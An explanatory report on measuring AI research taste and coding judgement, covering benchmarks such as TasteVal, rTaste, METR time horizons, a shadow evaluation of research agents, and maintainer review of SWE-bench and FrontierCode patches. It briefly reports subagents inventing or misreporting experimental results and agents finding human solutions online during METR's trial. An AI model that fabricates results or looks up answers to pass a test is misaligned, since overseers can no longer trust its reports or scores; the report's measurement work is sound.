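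The comparison with people used only 45 pairs. The system was right on 29 of them (64.4%), and a majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%). Choosing the best specialist on each topic after seeing the results would have raised the human score to 60%. The system was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, but this sample was too small to rule out guessing. The result on 1,585 pairs is much more precise, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

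A model might reach this accuracy through a shortcut, such as picking the longer or more complicated method. Wen and colleagues tested 289 possible shortcuts. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the better method and 69% when it pointed to the worse one. The system seems to have relied partly on such shortcuts, but it often chose correctly despite them.

Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning did not help. Wen and colleagues had the model generate explanations for the training pairs, then trained it on those that led to the right answer. It scored 48%, compared with 77% when trained on the outcomes alone. They suspect that many of the explanations were unsound, because the model's accuracy was close to chance when it wrote them.

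*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models, which matched or beat frontier models after training on past comparisons of ideas. It does not yet establish how much such a model would help someone choose which ideas to try.

### Learning from publication records

In many fields, no benchmark can show which research idea is better, but journals have been choosing between papers for decades. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on those choices. They reduced published articles in eight fields to short pitches containing only the research question and theory. The models had to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to, from "exceptional" to "limited", without seeing its name.

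The test used 120 pitches in management research. Forty-eight experts in that field, all journal editors or members of editorial boards, also took it.

| Who or what judged the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of experts, excluding ties | 41.6% |
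| Best model trained directly on the tiers | 59.2% |

The best model, Qwen3-4B, is small enough to train in about an hour on one graphics processor. It was trained on 4,479 examples and answered with a single label, without writing out any reasoning. In the other fields, the best trained models scored from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Their confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy, since the 10% of answers with the highest confidence were right about 95% of the time.

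Extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 here either. Across 1,520 pitches in all eight fields, it scored 31.2% with high reasoning effort and 32.3% with reasoning turned off. Gong and colleagues suggest that such judgement is largely tacit, so people and models can learn it from examples more easily than they can put it into words. But in TASTE, Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, so whether reasoning helps may depend on the model and the task.

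The frontier models' low scores partly reflect the four-tier format. Many rated the pitches too generously, and six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. When asked instead to choose the better of two pitches, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, against 84.3% for a specially trained GPT-4.1. The frontier models could often identify which idea had reached a better journal, but they did not place the boundaries between tiers where the field does. The human experts had a similar difficulty, agreeing moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on their exact tiers.

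A journal's status is also an imperfect measure of an idea's value. It can reflect fashion, and editors see a paper's methods and results as well as its research question. Gong and colleagues call publication tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of a paper's true quality. They prefer it to citation counts because citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections.

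The trained models also did worse on shorter pitches and on papers newer than their training data. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches further, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent work, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. The version trained on older papers rated too many pitches as exceptional, probably because competition for the best journals had increased.

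Even so, a small model with almost no agency predicted the journals' choices better than experienced editors and much more capable reasoning models. It ran no experiments and made no plans. This supports Karnofsky's view that a system can give good advice without acting. But the examples it learned from came from people who had read the papers, argued about them and chosen which to publish, so someone may still have to act to produce the knowledge.

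### Comparing proposals with later research

Recognising a good idea is easier than producing one, because somebody else has already narrowed the options. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, asked them to propose new work, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at proposing the same ideas.

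This method can penalise originality. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *What Proves You Wrong* that it rewards a model for finding the one path that researchers happened to take, so a model would get no credit for proposing an excellent experiment that nobody had thought of. Zhong and colleagues partly answer this objection. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these proposals were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. But this evidence relies on expert opinion, which the comparison was meant to avoid.

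Wang and colleagues also criticise open-ended judging, because the verdict can change with the writing style or the order of the proposals. They require each proposal to specify in advance the observation that would prove it wrong. In 1,200 comparisons of proposals from four frontier models, with each pair judged in both orders, they found a stable ranking that depended more on the quality of the proposed tests than on the writing. A proposal with a clear test can still address an unimportant question, so this method assesses tactical taste better than strategic taste.

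AI-written research proposals can sometimes pass as human work. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two in a real selection meeting for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the people who ranked them. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The researchers had chosen these two from 40, so the rankings partly reflect human taste.

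### Choosing the next step

Most decisions in research are smaller than choosing a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on real sessions from early 2026, in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposed step or the researcher's actual one was better.

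The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time. The comparison is useful because all the models faced the same situations, although each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, which favoured the models because a sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

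An overall comparison would depend on how often researchers take detours. Suppose every moment is like one of Anthropic's two samples, d is the share of detours and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. The judge would then prefer the model's suggestion this often:

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If 20% of moments were detours, the model would win about 29% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if detours made up over 68% of moments. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to rely on it.

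Using Claude as the judge is another weakness. It may favour suggestions that resemble its own, although the low figure on strong human moves shows that it does not always do so. The judge also had information about the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. This could lead to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people.

### Designing and interpreting experiments

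*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) removed most of the programming from a longer research task. On eight AI research problems, the model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work on the same problems with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the human baseline.

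They measured taste by how much computing time the experiments needed:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

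This is the best evidence that models' tactical taste has improved quickly and now exceeds that of experts on some problems. It also fits the prediction that judgement will improve fastest where a score follows soon after the choice. In TasteVal, someone else chose the problem, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems were too few to be sure of the drop.

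Other measures in the same study rose more slowly. The quality of the final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months relative to the human baseline, with no recent acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a problem often slows over time, so a slightly better solution can mean reaching the expert's score much earlier. Models also improved only gradually at predicting the results of individual experiments.

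The models were worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. The best human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the human solutions, and none of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, contained a component that was new to the literature.

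TasteVal gave its models a problem to solve, but *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let agents choose the question as well. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five cheap experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team. The models ranked their experiments and estimated the chance that each result would pass a threshold they had set. Separate agents then tried all 415 experiments, and three other AI systems assessed the results.

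These assessors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents often proposed the same follow-up, and on one paper all the larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument.

The agents were less successful at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice matched the assessors' favourite experiment more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the first experiment the agent wrote down. The assessors were also AI models, so agreeing with them is weaker evidence of good taste than a successful larger study would be.

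Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model to make the same forecasts. The copy saw the paper and the five proposals, but it had no search tool and could not read the paper's code or the first agent's reasoning. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments, though with only seven papers, a small benefit from that extra work could have gone unnoticed.

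## How well do agents do when they must set their own direction?

In most of the tests described so far, a model makes one choice at a time, such as picking the better of two proposals. A long project requires many choices, and the early ones limit what the later ones can achieve. For example, an agent that drops a good idea on the first day may spend the rest of the week working competently on a worse one.

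### Longer tasks with checkable answers

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original study. The longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

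METR needed harder tasks to measure this. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To measure a model's horizon, testers need some tasks that the model fails. If it completes nearly every task, they know its horizon is longer than their tasks but not how much longer.

METR compares its horizons to the work of a "low-context" person, such as a new hire or a remote contractor. An experienced employee who knows the project well may finish the same task much sooner, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace that employee for most of a week. The employee also knows which of the project's problems matter, whereas a newcomer, like the agent, relies on the task description for this.

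### Designing a useful evaluation

METR's update also included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR staff scored the designs. An evaluation can run without errors and still be useless, for example if it measures an ability nobody needs to know about or if a model can pass it with a trick.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR described newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks competent work rather than work that METR would use, but Newsroom America does not explain where the bar lies. The safest reading is that the designs improved within a year but were still not useful to METR.

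Like the ratings in TASTE, these scores are expert opinions of untested designs. But METR's staff build evaluations for a living and would use the designs themselves, so they are unusually well placed to judge whether a design would help them.

The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Each score takes an expert's time, so there will be few scores, and a small change in the experts' standards could be mistaken for a change in the models.

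METR (2026) found a similar contrast within one model, Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had completed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

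An agent that chooses a poor measure of success can waste all the work that follows. Suppose an agent is studying whether a training method makes a model more honest, and it counts how often the model expresses doubt because this is easy to measure. It could spend days raising that number without learning whether the model's answers had become more truthful. METR mentions the problem only briefly and for a single task, so it is unclear how often Mythos 5 chooses a poor measure.

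METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, an open-ended task in which an agent carries out research and writes a report, and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which gives a clear score. The Speedrun is a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 on the Speedrun and on LMCA, the benchmark of conceptual arguments.

The Speedrun was the main test result behind METR's conclusion about Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. A model can therefore improve a lot on METR's measures without comparable evidence that it chooses better directions.

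METR had access to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for only 10 business days each, and it relied partly on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summaries of the three later tests and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

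### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of ordinary work show how agents do on tasks that people needed done, rather than tasks invented for testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

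The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the process of running a finished model to produce answers. Checking a training run takes more judgement, because the checker has to decide whether an odd measurement is noise or an early sign of failure, and whether to stop an expensive run. Inference code is closer to pure execution, since engineers can measure whether it produces the right output and how fast it runs. Work that needs judgement is therefore not always harder for agents.

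Tasks also differ in difficulty for other reasons. Most training runs may be healthy most of the time, so an agent monitoring them could often succeed by reporting that nothing is wrong. In a large inference system, by contrast, one mistake can ruin hours of correct work. The agent may also need to know how the company's hardware and software fit together, which its engineers learned over years and may never have written down.

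The tasks also changed during the year. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty, but researchers were also giving agents longer and more complex work. A change in the mix of tasks can hide progress. For example, a hypothetical agent might improve from 60% to 70% on easy tasks and from 20% to 35% on hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a fifth of its work to three-fifths, its overall success rate falls from 52% to 49%.

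Grouping tasks by length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the three-hour tasks researchers delegate in August may be harder than those they delegated in January. Success can also rise even if the model stays the same, because researchers learn which tasks agents do well and how to describe them.

OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning. The company's success rates are therefore weak evidence of strategic judgement. Researchers may keep the planning for themselves because agents do it badly, because a wrong direction does more damage than a broken script, or because they like choosing what to work on. Only the first reason would be evidence against the agents' judgement, since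 the other two concern how much autonomy researchers want to give them.

### Why horizons at work look shorter

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks agents can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. For real work, he uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. For benchmarks, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into a predicted METR horizon.

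At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam says the gap exists because benchmark designers prefer tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He also says it is widening, citing the fact that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

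Naam also lists three replies to his argument. The first is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, and METR's own results support this. METR's longest measured horizon is 27 hours at 50% success, whereas Naam estimates 26.7 hours at 80%. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as in METR's original study, METR's figure corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80% success. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. Naam's largest ratios may therefore be about five times too high, but a large gap remains.

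Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so OpenAI's and Google's figures would understate what the best agents can do. This could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's work with the best model from any company. It would explain much less of the 33-fold ratio, because there Naam matched the benchmark estimate to the models in use. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data on its own staff's work.

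The remaining reply is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. Benchmark designers usually remove such tasks. Their effect on a horizon can be surprisingly large, as a small change to the time-horizon formula shows. If u is the share of impossible tasks, then:

P(success) = (1 − u) / (1 + (t / h)^β)

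Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on possible tasks and an 80% horizon of two hours, which keeps METR's original ratio and makes β about 0.86. Adding impossible tasks of every length changes the measured horizons as follows:

| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
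| 19% | 5.7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

The agent is equally capable in every row. With 15% impossible tasks, its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its original length, while its 50% horizon falls only to two-thirds. With 20% impossible tasks, it cannot reach 80% success however short the tasks are. Because Naam uses the 80% horizon, his comparison is very sensitive to a small share of impossible tasks.

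OpenAI's results are roughly what we would expect if some tasks were impossible. Its agents succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so the 80% horizon was closer to a tenth of the 50% horizon than to a fifth. But the same pattern would appear if real tasks of equal length varied more in difficulty than benchmark tasks do. Agents might also lack information that the researchers forgot to provide.

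Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what an agent will reliably finish at work, but his comparison cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from poor judgement. An agent that recognised an impossible request and reported it after five minutes would have judged well, but a measure that counts only completed tasks would record a failure.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

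Finding out why long projects fail requires examining what the agents did. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The papers' own authors graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

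One question was about the personas language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing time for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. In the group's earlier work, a similar setup had built and released an iPhone app.

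The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They said the data and experiments were poorly chosen, the writing was unclear and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The reviewer of the paper on tables called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal inside the model could work because the few it had tried did not.

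Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong later, when they had to decide what the first results meant and what to do about them.

The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The tables agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, although it had 110 hours left. It then decided to write about why the task could not be done.

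The agents rejected ideas after small experiments, mostly with artificial or hand-picked data. If a small experiment detects a working method only half the time, an agent that tries each method once will discard half of the methods that work. Testing each method four times and keeping any that succeeds at least once would reduce this to about 6%. It would also let through more methods that don't work, but the agents had enough time to check them.

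### Ignoring good advice

Each agent could send its paper to outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished document. The subagents pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, such as the hand-picked data, and did not accept either paper in any of about 15 rounds of revision.

The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They kept the same basic approach, although they could have started a fresh subagent with no record of the failed attempts. This resembles a knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right choice when asked but acts otherwise. The agents struggled partly because the AI reviews listed fatal flaws beside many minor ones, and they gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

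The two agents also managed their resources poorly. Neither spent even half of its $3,000, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour because they learn from human writing how much a person can do.

When the researchers repeated the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold, the agent made the opposite mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and left almost 100 hours unused. It found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contained no new contribution.

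Extended reasoning improved the work. In trial runs without it, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. But the same basic failures appeared with and without extended reasoning. After the trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. The model made broad changes based on a single example, repeating the mistake it was supposed to correct.

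The agents showed better judgement about honesty, and were much better at recognising false results than weak experiments. They began with ambitious claims but abandoned them when the evidence was unfavourable. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

### How far the failures generalise

The study covers only two research questions, too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) provides broader evidence from seven leading models and 36 long research tasks. It concludes that current agents operate "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". Within a bounded problem, they can find practical directions, build working solutions and improve them. TasteVal found the same strength when its models had a fixed problem and their work was scored quickly.

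The shadow evaluation also lacks a direct human comparison, since nobody asked a researcher to answer either question in six days. The original authors spent months and used far more computing time, so a human paper written in a week might also have been rejected. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers mainly criticised the choice of experiments, not the number. More time alone is therefore unlikely to have got the papers accepted, but this doesn't show how well a person would have done.

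Some of the failures may have come from the setup. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have contributed to the paper about why the task was impossible. The scaffold bug also forced the tables agent to restart its session 14 times, and it lost some of its working context each time. The personas agent restarted only five times, yet its paper had similar weaknesses.

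The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The paper's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged poorly or became locked into an early belief. The logs clearly show that the agents stopped exploring early and kept weak approaches, but they don't show which explanation is right.

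Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They also suggest that developers could improve agents by using the AI reviewers' verdicts as rewards in training, if the reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

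## Does code that passes its tests reflect good technical decisions?

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did the engineering well but chose their experiments badly. Engineering also involves choices, such as how to structure a program and how much of it to change, and a program can work even when some of those choices are bad. Researchers look for bad choices by running automated tests to check that the code behaves correctly, then having an expert read the same code and decide whether the project should accept it. When code passes the tests but the expert rejects it, the reason is often a poor technical decision.

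Open-source software suits this method because anyone can already propose a change, known as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 problems taken from such projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Epoch AI explains that the grader then checks whether the agent's patch passes a set of tests that the original code failed, and still passes a set that the original code passed.

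### What the tests don't check

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to add one function for printing all of a program's warnings, so that the code would control where warnings go in a single place. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each warning.

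A patch can also pass its tests while solving too little or changing too much. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same mistake exists in a similar part, fixing only the reported case can pass the tests but leave the mistake in the other part. A patch that rewrites unrelated files gives the maintainers more to check and more that can go wrong later. Missing documentation doesn't stop the program from running, but it makes the next developer's work harder.

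### METR's two comparisons

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial that graded code by both automated tests and human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge.

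| Problem METR found | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core functionality were about as common in code that passed its tests as in code that failed. Four passing attempts are far too few to establish a pattern, and many of the faults were careless omissions rather than bad designs. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing attempts mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task.

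In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years earlier or more recently. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also reflect differences of opinion. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

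adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore have an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their automatic scores on average. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Only part of this gap concerns judgement. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which are execution errors that the tests missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Its time horizon was 39 minutes when measured by the automatic tests, slightly longer than Claude Opus 4's 35, but two minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions, compared with four for Opus 4. These horizons are rough estimates,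 but they illustrate how two models can look equally capable on tests and differ in how much of their code people would accept.

The study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. It also found only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year across all five models, but by only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at their release.

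### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass without making any of the decisions behind it. In METR's 2025 trial, several agents found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those attempts.

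The overly strict tests come from how the benchmark was built. As OpenAI explained in a later audit, developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not every valid solution. For example, a test might require an exact error message that isn't in the problem description.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed. Even a share that small matters more as models improve. If 40 of the 500 problems reject every valid solution, they account for 11% of the failures of a model that solves 30% of the benchmark. For a model that solves 85%, they account for more than half, so most of its failures are due to the benchmark. Stricter tests wouldn't help, because they would reject more good solutions and still not check the design.

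### Grading code by maintainers' standards

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether maintainers would merge an agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed their criteria for judging a patch and marked as "blockers" those a patch must meet before they would merge it.

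According to Lu and colleagues, the grader applies these criteria by first running hidden tests, which a language model adapts when a valid solution has different function names. It then checks that the patch stays within limits on which files and how many lines it changes. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. Finally, a language model compares the patch with the maintainers' written criteria for design and style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

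Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and added 43% more blockers. It also put more weight on requirements that an agent should infer from the code, such as fixing every instance of a bug. Eight models that scored 44% to 55% on version 1.1 scored 18% to 46% on version 2.0.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. This is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style:

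average score = share of patches that pass all blockers × average score of those patches

If the passing patches scored 85% on average, Fable 5.2 would have cleared all the blockers about 58% of the time. The share can't be lower than 49.1%. The best public models therefore meet the maintainers' essential requirements on at least about half of these tasks, in one attempt from a short description.

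Comparing this with a good human programmer is harder. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, and the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks. Reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged solutions, so much of the code that people accept in practice might also lose points.

### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic gives a more favourable account of its models' code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Many employees thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 but was now about as good, though some disagreed.

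The 80% figure shows how much Anthropic relies on Claude, but not how often its engineers reject Claude's code. If Claude proposed 900 lines for every 100 that people wrote, and reviewers accepted 45% of Claude's lines and all the human lines, Claude would still account for about 80% of the merged code.

Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two to three days. Claude had to use technical judgement to decide what to test next, and the result was quick to check.

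Another Claude model judged these sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. That standard works well for diagnosing a crash but less well for designing software, because users won't correct a bad design they don't notice, and the problems it causes may appear months after the session.

The employees' opinions partly avoid this problem, since the employees have to maintain the code. But they work for Anthropic, which sells the model and describes no blind comparison like METR's. Human review has also become a bottleneck there, which may tempt engineers to approve code less carefully. Claude now automatically reviews every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but the estimate concerns errors in behaviour more than quality of design.

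Anthropic's account and the FrontierCode results can both be right. At Anthropic, Claude works in a codebase it largely wrote, and engineers can redirect it, whereas on FrontierCode it gets one attempt at each task in somebody else's project.

### Weak judgement, missing context or the wrong training?

An agent may write unacceptable code because it doesn't know a project's conventions. An experienced maintainer remembers which shortcuts caused trouble, and may never have written this down. But missing context is unlikely to explain every case. METR checked its 2025 tasks by hand and concluded that none required private knowledge. Lu and colleagues gave agents each project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style, yet Opus 4.8 split its warnings between two routes. Avoiding that mistake required understanding the purpose of the request, which the description made fairly clear.

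Researchers could measure the effect of context by giving skilled programmers who are new to a project the same tasks and documents as the agents. If maintainers rejected the newcomers' patches as often as the agents', unfamiliarity with the project would be the likely cause. Researchers could also give the agents the maintainers' comments on earlier patches and see how much the rejection rate falls.

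A different experiment would show whether the agent can recognise good code. It could read two patches that both pass the tests and predict which one the maintainers accepted. If it can't, its technical judgement is weak. If it chooses correctly but writes code like the rejected patch, it has a knowing-doing gap, and asking it to review its own work before submitting might fix much of the problem.

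The remaining explanation, which METR raised in 2025, is that training rewards code only for passing tests, as in the example of the clean and tangled database designs. But METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 more in code quality than in passing tests.

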